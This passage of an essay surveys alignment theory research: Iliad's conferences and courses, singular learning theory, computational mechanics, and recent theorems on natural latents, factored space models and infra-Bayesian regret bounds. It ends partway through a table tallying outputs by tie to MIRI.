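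Gietelink Oldenziel also helped organise a smaller series at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* lists 17 possible topics, including updateless decision theory, embedded agency, logical inductors and infra-Bayesianism. Most are narrow problems or are closely related to them, and the list includes neither singular learning theory nor computational mechanics. The organisers provided meals but could not pay for travel or accommodation.

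| Meeting | Place | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ILIAD, August–September 2024 | Lighthaven | about 120 attended |
| Agent Foundations, March 2025 | Carnegie Mellon | 30–40 planned |
| ODYSSEY, August 2025 | Lighthaven | more than 100 |
| Agent Foundations, March 2026 | Carnegie Mellon | about 35 planned |
| AENEID, August 2026 | Lighthaven | 150–200 planned |

The broad series was due to grow by at least a quarter between 2024 and 2026, according to ILIAD's announcement of AENEID, while the narrow one stayed the same size. But planned sizes reflect rooms and budgets more than how many people wanted to come. In its announcement, Iliad warned applicants to the 2026 Carnegie Mellon meeting that space was limited, so the organisers may have capped it well below demand.

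Neither series is very separate from the founding community. One covers MIRI's problems but meets at a university, while the other, where outside theories are most prominent, meets on the rationalists' own campus. The same organisers run both. The Iliad Project, the nonprofit behind them, describes its purpose as foundational research in alignment theory. The conference announcements name no funders.

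### Iliad's courses

Iliad has also started training people. It began with *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, a six-week programme for mathematicians and physicists with a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000. Iliad's announcement of the Intensive and Fellowship describes the two London programmes that replaced the residency in 2026. The Intensive is a month of teaching, and the Fellowship, which Iliad runs with PrincInt, is three months of research with a mentor.

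The first Intensive, in April 2026, had 20 one-day modules. According to Iliad, one covered agent foundations, one covered singular learning theory, and one covered in-context learning and "belief state geometry", which comes from computational mechanics. Others covered related subjects such as AIXI and world models. Every student therefore spent about the same time on each of the three theories, so what they chose to work on afterwards would be good evidence of the theories' appeal, but it is too early to have that evidence.

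Iliad admitted 16 of the 40 people who applied in April. It told one person that a few undergraduate courses and some self-taught algebra and analysis would probably have been enough to get in. Forty applicants is few for a course that covered several mathematical approaches to alignment and gave each student $5,000 for travel and housing. By comparison, the cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town had roughly a thousand applications for ten places. Mathematical alignment research as a whole may have few potential recruits, whichever topic they prefer.

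Iliad has still expanded quickly. Its *Fall 2026 Programs* announcement (2026) lists four more Intensives in London and California between August and November. Iliad (2026) then added three more groups of fellows, citing short timelines and the number and quality of its applicants.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed singular learning theory over about twenty years with his students and a few collaborators. It deals with Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of a model's parameters and revises these probabilities as data arrive. Classical statistics assumes that each setting produces a different model, but neural networks break this assumption. In many of them, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it doesn't change what the network does.

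Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that that kind of freedom is the boring part of the theory (Filan, 2024, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*). He said the interesting part is that some solutions leave the parameters more room to move than others, and a Bayesian learner favors solutions with more room.

A number called the learning coefficient, λ, measures this room, and a lower λ means more of it. Watanabe proved that when the number of examples *n* is large, and leaving out smaller terms,

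F ≈ *n*L + λ log *n*

F, the free energy of a region of parameter settings, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the region gives to the data. L is the average loss, or error, of the best setting in the region. The learner assigns most of its probability to the region with the lowest free energy, so it trades accuracy against simplicity.

A model with one weight *w* shows where λ comes from. Suppose the loss is *w*², so zero is the perfect setting, and all settings are equally likely beforehand. After *n* examples, the probability of the data at a given *w* is proportional to e^(−*nw*²). Adding this up over all *w* gives √(π/*n*). The negative logarithm of that is ½ log *n* plus a constant, so λ, the coefficient of log *n*, is 1/2.

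If the loss is *w*⁴ instead, substituting *u* = *n*^(1/4)*w* turns the total of e^(−*nw*⁴) into a constant times *n*^(−1/4), so λ = 1/4. The curve *w*⁴ is flatter near zero than *w*², so more settings are nearly as good as the best one. With 10,000 examples, the settings that fit well lie within about 0.01 of zero for *w*² and within about 0.1 for *w*⁴.

When several weights each contribute a square, their coefficients add. Murfet compares a solution whose loss is locally a sum of ten squares, with λ = 5, to one that uses only eight, with λ = 4. If the ten-square solution's loss is 0.01 lower per example, the learner should favor the simpler solution until 0.01*n* exceeds log *n*, at about 650 examples, and then switch to the more accurate one. Researchers call such a switch a phase transition.

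Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating, and Murfet admits that no theorem shows the prediction holds for both. His group therefore looked for similar stages in real training. They found four or five distinct stages in the training of language models with about three million parameters, most of them hard to see in the loss curve. Murfet did not know whether very large models behave the same way. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critical post, adds that in networks with many parameters the formula's error can be enormous when data is finite.

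Timaeus was set up in 2023 to apply this theory to alignment. According to its director, Hoogland, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), Murfet and his students were doing most of the theoretical work by late 2024, while Timaeus ran experiments. In one project, researchers measured λ separately for each "attention head", a component that moves information between positions in a text. During training, λ changed differently in heads with different jobs, which helped the researchers find a mechanism in which two layers together close brackets and quotation marks in the right order. They checked this in several ways, including by disabling the connections between the heads involved, but Hoogland said they still did not fully understand the model.

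### Computational mechanics

James Crutchfield and other physicists developed computational mechanics to work out what a system must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. They group all pasts that lead to the same forecast. For example, if a machine prints 0s and 1s at random but never prints two 1s in a row, a forecaster has to remember only whether the last symbol was a 1. Every history therefore falls into one of two groups.

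An observer usually can't be sure which hidden state a process is in, so it assigns each state a probability. With three hidden states, a belief is three probabilities that add up to one, and it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each new symbol the observer sees moves the point according to Bayes' rule, and for some processes the points it can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

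Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. In *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Riechers told Filan (2024) that it follows from a 2001 paper by Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield that anything predicting the next token as well as possible must also predict the entire future as well as possible. If that applies to transformers, the type of network behind language models, then a well-trained transformer should contain the whole belief, even though it is trained only to predict the next token.

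Adam Shai, Riechers and their colleagues tested this in 2024. They defined a process with three hidden states that produces the letters A, B and C, so they could calculate the correct belief after any string. They trained a small transformer on these strings without giving it any information about the hidden states. Then they recorded its internal activity and looked for a linear map from that activity to the triangle. A linear map can stretch, rotate and flatten, but not bend.

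The mapped points formed the fractal that the theory predicted, and it became sharper during training. The researchers also tried a process with five hidden states, in which some beliefs give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. The transformer's activity represented these beliefs differently, so it held more information than was needed to predict the next symbol.

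Critics had asked Alex Altair for this kind of result. A theory developed without neural networks in mind yielded a precise, correct prediction about one. But the processes were tiny, and Shai told Filan that a process capable of generating all the text on the internet would have far more states than the largest model has internal dimensions. Large models must therefore represent beliefs about those states in some compressed form, and neither Shai nor Riechers could yet say how.

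### How Murfet, Riechers and Shai came in

Gietelink Oldenziel helped recruit all three. Murfet is an algebraic geometer who became curious about deep learning after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human Go players and researchers found regular laws in how networks improve with more data. He opened Watanabe's book, thought geometry couldn't possibly be useful for statistics, and put it away for a while. He was later studying it with a few students when Gietelink Oldenziel emailed to ask what it could contribute to alignment. Murfet missed the first email, and when he did reply, he said it probably couldn't contribute anything.

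As a mathematician, he could immediately follow some alignment research by Kosoy and Garrabrant, but it seemed far from statistical learning. He changed his mind as he read more and became convinced that AI would keep improving. It was hard to spend his life on mathematics if a machine would soon do the same work for a few cents. In 2023 he outlined a way to study how structure develops in neural networks, and Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and others worked it out with him.

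Riechers had taken a course with Crutchfield as an undergraduate around 2005 and later did a PhD in his group. Image generators and ChatGPT unsettled him, but he did not think he had anything to offer. Then Gietelink Oldenziel contacted him to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought he sounded like "a crazy person" and explained that it would not work, because the theory was about systems that change over time and Riechers understood transformers to pass information in only one direction. They kept talking, and Riechers came to see that a transformer's reading of a text could be treated as a process in time.

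Shai was still in neuroscience, training rats to do simple tasks, when ChatGPT came out. He tried it about a week later and was shocked that such a simple design could behave so intelligently. He had come across computational mechanics about eight years earlier and bored his colleagues with it, but never found a way to use it on brains. He met Gietelink Oldenziel after tagging along with someone to a rationalist event he hadn't been invited to. He and Riechers later started working with Gietelink Oldenziel and the physicist Sarah Marzen.

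Riechers was about to take a job that would have led to a permanent post at a Spanish university. He gave it up once the joint research began to go well, and went through MATS to learn more about machine learning. He and Shai thanked the safety community for helping them start Simplex.

These accounts count against the strongest form of the recruitment claim. The community's channels reached a geometer in Melbourne, a physicist and a rat researcher, and the people they met were keen to help. But reaching them took a very persistent recruiter. Filan remarked that Gietelink Oldenziel's cold emails had now been crucial in two guests' stories. Recruitment that depends on one person's emails is hardly open, even if the field welcomes everyone who receives one.

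They also fit Gietelink Oldenziel's own view that academics take up problems when they can use skills they already have. Murfet could read the work of Garrabrant and Kosoy, but he joined the field to apply a theory he had been studying for years. The problem explanation predicts this pattern, in which outsiders arrive but bring their own problems. However, one mathematician's choice is weak evidence, and nobody seems to have pressed him to choose differently.

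### Did experiments make the difference?

One explanation for the contrast is that people could test ideas from singular learning theory and computational mechanics. A researcher at Timaeus or Simplex can train a small network and try an idea on it, whereas Altair still had no theory to test after three years. If this is why the two theories grew, a lack of feedback probably held back work on the narrow problems.

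The obvious objection is that Timaeus and Simplex do interpretability, which was growing anyway because of language models. The recruits' accounts support this. All three began to worry about AI, or to take it seriously, because of what neural networks could do. None said they had been looking for a subject with experiments. Murfet and Riechers also turned Gietelink Oldenziel down at first because they could not see how their theories would apply, and changed their minds when they could.

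During his years in neuroscience, Shai had the theory and laboratory animals to test it on, but he made no progress until he turned to transformers. He needed a system that suited the theory, as well as the chance to run experiments. Transformers suit computational mechanics unusually well because they are trained to predict sequences and researchers can record everything that happens inside them. Language models therefore supplied both the interest and the experiments, so the history of these two theories doesn't show which of those attracted people.

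The Alignment Research Center is a partial check, because it also studies neural networks but mostly through mathematics. By Stephen McAleese's count, it was half the size of Timaeus in 2025, which suggests that studying neural networks doesn't guarantee growth. But Simplex was smaller still, despite a striking experimental result.

The timing does not fit a simple explanation based on feedback either. Murfet described Timaeus's programme as "quite a speculative proposal" in mid-2023, and most of the supporting experiments came later, but Timaeus already had about ten people at the end of that year. So its first recruits joined because they expected to be able to test the theory, or because they liked the people or the mathematics, not because the tests had succeeded. Simplex was founded after its main result. I think the prospect of getting feedback helped both groups, mostly because it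 let people who knew the mathematics see what work they could start on. How fast each group grew after that probably depended more on money and its founders' plans.

The comparison is also less controlled than it looks, because Timaeus had much more money than Kosoy's group and the opinions of MIRI's founders did not affect all the topics equally. Soares and Yudkowsky had publicly lost hope in MIRI's agent foundations work, but Murfet explained the purpose of singular learning theory using Soares's argument that a system's general abilities may survive a change of circumstances better than the good behaviour its developers trained into it. Murfet hoped to find out which patterns a network learns deeply enough to keep. Respect for MIRI's founders may have helped the newer theory while it hurt the older one.

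Work on some topics was also easier to publish than work on others. Machine-learning conferences accept papers about the insides of neural networks, so researchers at Timaeus and Simplex can get academic credit more easily than people working on self-trust. The organisers of ILIAD knew this when they started a peer-reviewed *Proceedings*. They explained that academic journals were poorly suited to abstract and long-term alignment research (ILIAD, 2025). They generally wanted to avoid reviewing papers that existing journals could handle well, such as almost all interpretability papers.

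Their first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. Each author had to review two other submissions, chosen at random and often outside the author's expertise. For the second issue, they promised decisions within about two months and offered reviewers roughly $200 for a useful report. They had been unsure whether enough people would submit papers, and were pleased that enough did. People were evidently willing to write papers on these subjects once someone would review them, which somewhat supports the publication claim. But nine papers is a small number for a conference of 120 people, and it is too soon to know whether a university hiring committee would give them any weight.

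Meetings may also help researchers develop shared standards, the lack of which is often treated as part of the problems' difficulty. *Research Reflections*, by a researcher with ten years in AI safety, describes a long series of partnerships that began with a common project and slowly drifted apart. Without an agreed paradigm, each person judged progress by their own taste, and eventually those tastes conflicted. This began to change at the Carnegie Mellon conference in spring 2025. One of ILIAD's founders replied that they had started the conference series because they suspected the research directions had more in common than people assumed. Another reader had noticed the same mathematical tools in several people's work. If researchers can reach agreement by spending a week together, some of their earlier disagreement came from how rarely they met.

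For the other two theories, Gietelink Oldenziel found people who already knew the right mathematics and argued with them until they saw a use for it. A fairer comparison would need someone to do the same for the narrow problems, such as decision theory and self-trust, by writing to logicians, game theorists and philosophers and offering money to those who agreed to work on them. Herrmann's route from a PIBBSS fellowship to leading ILIAD's agent foundations track suggests that some would be interested. There is no public record of how many such people anyone has approached.

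## What has the work outside MIRI proved?

Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the few people working on these problems published several theorems. These bear on one version of the problem explanation, which says that nobody has posed the questions of agent foundations well enough to answer, or divided them into pieces small enough to publish. A theorem is evidence against this if its definitions are exact, its proof is correct and it answers something close to the original question. Three of the new results, on translating concepts, on causes and on learning, are precise enough to check against these conditions.

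### Natural latents

A latent variable, such as the bias of a coin, is something that a person or a statistical model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. Two people can predict the same flips equally well and explain them with quite different latents, so agreement about predictions does not guarantee that either can translate the other's concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when a translation must exist, whether between a person and an AI system or between an old scientific theory and its successor.

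Imagine that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: to anyone who knows the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, and X₂ gives none about X₁.
- Redundancy: X₁ on its own determines the latent, and so does X₂ on its own.

For example, suppose X₁ and X₂ are each a pair of binary digits. Their first digits always match, and separate coin tosses decide their second digits. The shared first digit is a natural latent because anyone can read it off either pair, and once they know it, the rest of X₁ doesn't help them predict X₂.

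If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Suppose some value of Bob's latent did not determine the shared digit. With that value, X₁ could begin with 0, and X₂ could begin with 1. Mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given that value, so both would sometimes happen together. But the first digits always match, so every value of Bob's latent must determine the shared digit, even if Bob has never thought of it as a separate thing.

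The converse also holds, so under these assumptions natural latents are the only ones with a guaranteed translation. Bob can use X₁ itself as a latent, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more from it about X₂. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of whatever Bob uses, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version that tolerates error, measured in bits. If mediation fails by at most *m* bits, and X₁ and X₂ each leave at most *r* bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most *m* + 2*r* bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

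They tested this on a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The coin is flipped 1,000 times (X₁) and then another 1,000 times (X₂). Bob's latent is the bias, which mediates exactly, so *m* is zero. Alice's latent is whether the first batch came up mostly heads. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, and the remaining uncertainty about Alice's answer is 0.058 bits, calculated with a short computer program. Almost all of that comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, because the answer is hardly in doubt for other coins. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's answer. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is about three times the actual value but still useful.

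The main limit is that many situations have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that each of them determines on its own. If the first digits in the example matched only 75% of the time, there would be no such quantity. The clearest physical example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas, which anyone can estimate very precisely from one small region and which accounts for nearly everything that distant regions have in common.

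Alice and Bob must also agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Even then, they have to find out which of their words refer to natural latents. The theorem also doesn't cover how hard the translation would be to compute, which could matter a great deal if Bob is a large neural network.

### A failed proof and its replacement

In earlier work, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that X₁ alone gives as much information about the latent as X₁ and X₂ do together, even if neither determines it. The shared digit combined with an unseen coin toss meets this condition. They called latents like this "stochastic", and those that X₁ or X₂ fully determines "deterministic".

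In this example, dropping the unseen toss turns the stochastic latent into a deterministic one. They conjectured that something similar always works when the conditions hold only approximately, and in April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

The researchers who had offered the bounty closed it in August with their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They had spent most of four months on the proof and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. One reader had begun to fear that the whole approach required mathematics too hard to get through, and took the proof as a sign that deeper progress was possible.

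Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty as a Dovetail project. They studied the published proof instead, and after about 20 hours found that one step was invalid. The step replaced a latent with a new version that was supposed to be only slightly worse, but in some cases the error could grow without limit. Lorell helped them strengthen the counterexamples.

In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had also failed to prove the conjecture but still thought it was true. In the worst case they found, the best deterministic latent had about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two.

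Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell announced a proof that language models had written over about a month of experiments in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It shows that for any finite X₁ and X₂, the best deterministic latent has at most 1,771 times the total error of any stochastic one. That constant is too large to be much use. A stochastic latent with an error of 0.001 bits would guarantee only a deterministic latent with an error of up to 1.77 bits, more than the one bit that a yes-or-no concept can hold. Volunteers soon cut the constant to 96, and one of them extended the result to more than two observables. The lowest possible constant is at least 1.948.

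The two theorems in *Natural Latents* do not depend on this conjecture, which was meant to show that using the stricter definition lost little generality. Even so, the episode is evidence that part of this research gets quick and reliable feedback. Two people who took up the topic partly to practise the proofs found a fatal error in the experts' work, and the experts accepted the correction.

Checking a proof does not show whether the theorem matters, though. One volunteer who put a lot of computing effort into the constant did not think the problem was especially important for the wider programme.

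### Criticism of natural abstractions

That wider programme is Wentworth's work on the natural abstractions hypothesis, that different minds converge on similar concepts. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), its most thorough critics, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results and then criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

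They found that several key claims had no theoretical support. Wentworth largely agreed and admitted he had been overexcited about one of them. He had assumed from his experience with physics that a few numbers can usually summarize the quantities that different parts of a system share, but he conceded that this might not be true in general.

Jenner and colleagues disagreed with Wentworth about method. They pointed out that experiments on neural networks were already showing whether different networks learn similar features, and they were unsure whether Wentworth's theory had come much closer to a major experimental test in two years. Wentworth replied that he already had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but that it was hard to know whether an experiment on the details he was still working out would measure the right thing.

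Natural latents partly address the complaint about precision, since they come with definitions, error bounds and a proof that the conditions are necessary. The complaint about experiments still stands, because *Natural Latents* contains no measurements of a neural network. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth expected to get feedback by checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems, and planned to keep working on foundations until very late.

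The theorem also does not prove the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell proved that a translation exists if one mind uses a natural latent, but they gave only informal reasons to expect that minds will use natural latents. One is that a mind with limited capacity should favour them because they are the smallest summaries that still carry everything X₁ and X₂ share.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, by a member of Alex Altair's first fellowship, argued that the usefulness of an abstraction depends on the observer, and pointed to systems that had not converged on the same abstractions. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis did not count such systems as evidence against it, saying it was really about the environments that minds find themselves in. The fellow then asked what would count as strong evidence against it, a fair question that the natural-latent theorems do not settle. Another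 critic questioned even the standard physical example, arguing that physicists must choose how coarsely to describe a gas before they can derive its temperature from the motion of its particles.

Nate Soares of MIRI published his own review in March 2023. He admired Wentworth's intuitions and his ambition to solve the whole problem, but found the technical ideas oversold whenever he looked closely. Wentworth still spent most of the next two years on natural latents, and Harwood, Gillen and several volunteers later joined him. This is only one case, but it counts somewhat against the deference claim, because the review should have damaged the programme if the founders' opinions decided what people worked on.

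Sam Eisenstat's "condensation" is another theory of where concepts come from. Standard information theory studies how to store information in the least space. Eisenstat asked how to store it so that a person can answer each question by consulting only a small part of it. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Abram Demski describes condensation as sorting information into separate droplets instead of mashing it together as compression does. For the paired digits, a good arrangement would use three notes, one with the shared digit for questions about either pair, and one for each of the other digits. Roughly, Eisenstat's main theorem is that any two agents who organise the same data well enough will end up with the same concepts. *Elementary Condensation*, one reader's introduction to the forty-page paper, says the theory strongly resembles Wentworth's hypothesis. *Research directions in condensation*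 lists other introductions by Demski, by Gillen and a co-author, and by Kirchner, so several people besides Eisenstat now understand the theory well enough to explain it.

### Factored space models

Eisenstat also helped develop a theory of causes that operate at different levels of detail. Scientists usually draw causes as a graph, with arrows running from each cause to its effects. A rule called "d-separation" lets them read off which variables are independent, and which become independent once someone knows a third. Ideally, the graph shows exactly the independences that exist. But Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) showed in *Factored space models* that this is generally impossible when some variables completely determine others, as the energies of a gas's particles determine its temperature.

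A small version of their example uses three coins. Toss two of them, and let X be the full result and Y the number of heads. Let Z be a count of those heads that is one too high whenever the third coin lands heads. The obvious graph is X → Y → Z, which implies that X gives no further information about Z once Y is known. Y also gives no further information about Z once X is known, because X determines Y, but the graph does not imply this. No other arrangement of arrows works either, because under the rules of d-separation, any graph that implies both facts also implies that Z is unrelated to X and Y, which is false.

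A factored space model starts from separate sources of randomness, called factors, instead of arrows. Here the factors are the three coins, and there are eight possible outcomes. Every variable is a function of the outcome, and its "history" is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are "structurally independent" if their histories share no factors.

| Variable | History | History if X is known | History if Y is known to be 1 |
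|---|---|---|---|
| X, the full result | coins 1 and 2 | none | coins 1 and 2 |
| Y, the number of heads | coins 1 and 2 | none | none |
| Z, the careless count | coins 1, 2 and 3 | coin 3 | coin 3 |

Initially, Z shares coins 1 and 2 with both X and Y, so it depends on them. The histories of Y and Z no longer overlap once X is known, and those of X and Z no longer overlap once Y is known. The model therefore shows both facts that the graph could not show together.

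New information can link factors. If we learn that exactly one of the first two coins landed heads, we can work out the second from the first. The definition of history therefore requires that the condition not link any factor inside the history to one outside it, so the history of X still contains both coins when Y is 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are statistically independent given it under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent of each other. The corresponding theorem for d-separation in causal graphs, a standard result, is a special case.

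The words "every possible" matter because some independence is accidental. Let D be 1 if the first two coins differ and 0 if they match. With fair coins, knowing the first coin is no help in guessing D. But if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the coins match with probability 0.51 when the first is heads and 0.49 when it is tails. The history of D contains the first coin, so the model correctly treats the independence as a coincidence. (The paper makes the first coin unfair instead, which would leave the two variables independent. This slip does not affect the theorem.)

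Histories also give a kind of time order. One variable comes before another if its history lies inside the other's, so the first coin comes before D. Researchers can compare any two variables this way, including ones that would never appear together in a causal graph.

The theory covers only finite sets of outcomes, and its models can become very large. Translating a causal graph requires a separate factor for each combination of values that a variable's direct causes can take, so an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 factors. Data alone do not determine the factors, since any probability distribution fits a trivial model with only one factor. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped the theory would help people interpret neural networks and understand agents whose actions result from their own predictions, but they did not develop either application.

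### Learning when every hypothesis is incomplete

The third result concerns a difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant had illustrated with AIXI, an ideal agent whose hypotheses can never include itself. Any learner smaller than its world has a similar problem. The usual guarantees that a Bayesian learner will learn to act well assume that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. This assumption, which learning theorists call "realizability", is reasonable for a learner playing a board game but not for one controlling a robot in a kitchen.

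Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, replaced exact hypotheses with incomplete ones. In each round, a learner chooses an action, observes what happens and receives a reward between 0 and 1. An incomplete hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions for each action, instead of just one. It counts as true if the actual distribution is always in the set. That distribution can change from round to round and can depend on the learner's past behaviour. A robot could therefore have exact predictions about objects and only loose ones about people.

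Suppose a learner can play either of two slot machines, A and B. One hypothesis is that A pays at least 0.7 on average, and another is that B pays at least 0.8. If an opponent keeps changing A's average between 0.7 and 1, no fixed probability describes the machine, but the first hypothesis is still true. Anyone who plays A for 10,000 rounds is therefore guaranteed an expected total of at least 7,000.

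Appel and Kosoy define regret as the difference between the best guarantee that a true hypothesis provides and what the learner expects to earn. If the guarantee is 7,000 and the learner expects to earn 6,900, its regret is 100. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a good algorithm must have low regret for each of them. If B pays at least 0.8, the learner must earn close to 8,000.

The learner is only as cautious as its best true hypothesis requires, which partly answers the objection that an agent that plans for the worst case will be too timid. However, the standard is lower than the usual one, which compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it partly because earlier researchers had shown that, in some problems of this kind, regret by the usual standard must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

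Their algorithm makes predictions using an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who wins money whenever the market's odds stray too far from what that hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the bettor for a true hypothesis kept winning, it would eventually have more than that fixed total, which is impossible, so the odds must come close to satisfying every true hypothesis. Another bettor bets against overoptimistic forecasts of reward. Appel and Kosoy credit the idea partly to logical induction, MIRI's 2016 result.

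After *T* rounds, they proved,

regret ≤ 2*T*·D(ε) + *a* + 2*T*δ

Here D(ε), the "decision-estimation coefficient", is roughly the reward per round that a learner could lose if a hypothesis it can barely tell apart from its current forecasts is true. It adapts a measure that Foster and colleagues developed for exact hypotheses. ε measures how closely such hypotheses resemble the forecasts, *a* is the total by which the forecasts overstate rewards, and δ is the probability that the forecasting method fails.

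With *N* hypotheses, ε² is ln(2*N*/δ)/*T*, so ε grows slowly as hypotheses are added. If δ is 0.01, going from a thousand hypotheses to a million raises the logarithm only from 12.2 to 19.1. If D(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, and δ is set to shrink as *T* grows, total regret grows roughly as the square root of *T*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss per round is about 1% after 10,000 rounds and 0.1% after a million.

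Appel and Kosoy applied this to two known problems. The first is the robust version of linear bandits, a standard problem. The earlier regret bound grew with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, and theirs grows in proportion to that number. In the second problem, the learner plays *T* episodes of *H* steps in a world with *S* states and *A* actions. Their regret bound is about *H*√(*S*³*AT*), compared with an earlier *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3).

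The new bound is better only for long runs. Part of the difference between the two bounds comes from how they scale rewards. After correcting for that, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once *T* exceeds *S*⁷*A*. With two actions, that is about 156,000 episodes for five states and 20 million for ten.

Appel and Kosoy acknowledge other limits. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one could match its bound. The regret they can guarantee is also higher than the regret they can show to be unavoidable. When D(ε) shrinks as the square root of ε, for example, the first grows as *T*^(3/4) and the second as *T*^(1/2).

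For alignment, a more serious limit is that the learner can't make an irreversible mistake, as a powerful AI system could. Each hypothesis allows the same set of outcomes in every round, whatever the learner did earlier, so one bad choice can't permanently remove all the good options.

The learning-theoretic agenda is also hard for outsiders to read. When Kosoy announced the result on LessWrong in *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, a reader who thought it looked like a major result asked for a simpler explanation. Kosoy told them to read the paper, saying the first 13 pages explained all the results and the rest was proofs. That advice is reasonable for readers who know learning theory, but it leaves most of the forum's readers unable to judge the work.

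### Did leaving MIRI change the work?

| Work | Authors' affiliations | Where it appeared | Checks and use by other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | none given; both authors list their LessWrong profiles | preprint, after an earlier version for ILIAD's proceedings | Harwood and Gillen found the flaw in the related proof; volunteers improved the later one |
| Factored space models | MIRI for four of the six authors, one of them also at PIBBSS; universities in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Copenhagen for the others | preprint | one co-author found a new proof of the main theorem; later use by others is unclear |
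| Regret bounds | CORAL and the Technion, a university in Israel | Conference on Learning Theory, 2025 | passed the conference's review; later use by others is unclear |

There is little sign that the team's departure from MIRI increased the amount of research. *Factored space models* came out about six months later, but four of its authors still listed MIRI as their affiliation, and Garrabrant had published the original theory in 2021 as "finite factored sets". Appel and Kosoy had been developing infra-Bayesianism since at least 2020. Wentworth and Lorell thanked the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for funding, so MIRI's decision probably made little direct difference to them. Condensation is the theory most likely to have appeared because of the change, but Eisenstat may well have started it at MIRI.

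The form of the work changed somewhat more. *Factored space models* shows what it takes to bring a MIRI theory to outside readers. Garrabrant devised the framework and found the first proof of the main theorem. Matthias Mayer then restated the theory and found a more elegant proof. Magdalena Wache, the former PIBBSS fellow, wrote most of the paper, worked out how the theory relates to causal graphs and connected it to the existing literature. This supports the publication claim, since the ideas had been public for three years before anyone presented them this way. But four of the six authors were at MIRI, so the institute's culture did not prevent such a paper.

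The regret bounds have the strongest claim to outside approval. Appel and Kosoy published them at a leading conference on the theory of machine learning, where reviewers had no particular reason to care about alignment. It helped that the paper extended a theory many of them already knew. The paper also improved two earlier bounds, one by other researchers and one by Kosoy. It is evidence against the view that nobody can divide agent foundations into publishable pieces. But MIRI's researchers could also publish through ordinary channels, and they presented a short version of logical induction at an academic conference in 2017.

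Authorship has widened a little, but not because of the departure. The three papers have ten authors between them. Lang had already criticised natural abstractions in detail before helping to explain Mayer's proof. Holger Dell, a computer scientist at Frankfurt and Copenhagen, advised the same group and edited its paper. It is unclear how he came to the subject. Most of the others have clear ties to MIRI, PIBBSS or LessWrong. Even the most academic of the three papers received money from MIRI, ARIA and two other funders.

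Published theorems are also a biased sample of the research, because they come from problems that people can already write papers about. Arb Research admit that their annual review mostly captures such problems too. The three papers deal with concepts, causes and learning, and none deals mainly with self-trust or corrigibility, the two original problems that bear most directly on whether people could correct a powerful AI system.

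## Have researchers without ties to MIRI taken up the same problems?

Most of the people who proved these theorems came to the field through MIRI, PIBBSS or LessWrong. Researchers without these ties provide a better test of the deference claim, because they don't need the founders' approval to get a job or publish a paper. A few outsiders have taken up embedded agency and shutdown, usually because MIRI had published a theorem they could use or because their own field was already studying a similar question. There is hardly any sign of outsiders working on self-trust.

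### A tally of the 2025 review

The 2025 review by Arb Research lists recent outputs for each research agenda. It lists 49 outputs in total under six headings that cover agent foundations, tiling, corrigibility (two headings), natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda. The table sorts 45 of these by their authors' closest tie to MIRI or its forums.

| Heading | MIRI | Forum or programme | None found |
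|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Tiling agents | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Corrigibility (two headings) | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Natural abstractions | 3 | 5 | 2 |
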